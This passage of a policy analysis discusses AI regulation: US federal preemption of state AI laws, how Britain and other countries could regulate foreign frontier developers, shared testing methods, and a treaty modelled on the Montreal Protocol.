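A federal ceiling can also displace more state law than its supporters advertise. Roll Call reports that the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI content, as well as the frontier laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts".

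Preemption can even block lawsuits for damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. An AI statute that limits how strict state rules can be should state expressly whether victims can still sue.

Congress could also combine the two approaches by setting a single national format and deadline for incident reports and letting states add substantive precautions. If it does want a ceiling, it should preempt state rules only once the federal duties are enforceable, so that companies are always subject to at least one set of rules. The June draft's three-year expiry date would return power to the states unless Congress extended the date, as it did with its limit on internet taxes.

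### Reaching foreign developers

Most of the best models come from companies in the United States and China. The Commons committee notes that these companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and any other country that writes a safety law has the same problem. A country can influence a foreign developer through what the developer wants there, usually customers, and through companies on its own territory that use the model.

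The British government tried to use that leverage on 19 October 2026, when it put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that left the details to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) explains that if an energy company relied on a foreign model, the model's developer could be regulated as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Smith objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine them.

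A developer might respond by leaving the market. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, and blames regulatory friction. Britain has no frontier safety law, so such a law cannot explain the British figure, but the figures show that companies sometimes treat these markets as optional. A small country acting alone would have little leverage over developers.

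Several countries acting together would have a stronger one, but besides agreeing on principles, they would need tests similar enough for one regulator to rely on another's results. Developers would then not have to repeat the tests for each country. Christoph notes that an international network, whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, is working on shared methods.

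Regulators also need legal permission to exchange confidential findings. The British proposal would restrict sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This excludes Japan and South Korea, so Britain could develop tests with them and then be unable to share a worrying result.

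Differences in national law create another gap. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for companies. A regulator there could ask a developer for documents on behalf of a foreign partner but could not fine the developer for refusing. An agreement would therefore have to require each member to give its regulator minimum powers, including access to models and the ability to enforce a partner's order.

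Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, also agreed to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, so staying out meant losing customers. An AI agreement could similarly bar a model from members' markets and data centres if its developer refuses inspection. The Protocol's members can also tighten the phase-out schedule for those chemicals without every country ratifying a new treaty.

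Customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals, but anyone can copy published model weights across a border in hours. A treaty's members would therefore have to regulate the cloud companies and businesses that run open-weight models. The members would also need the United States or China to join, since a ban on both countries' models would cut them off from nearly all the best systems. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.
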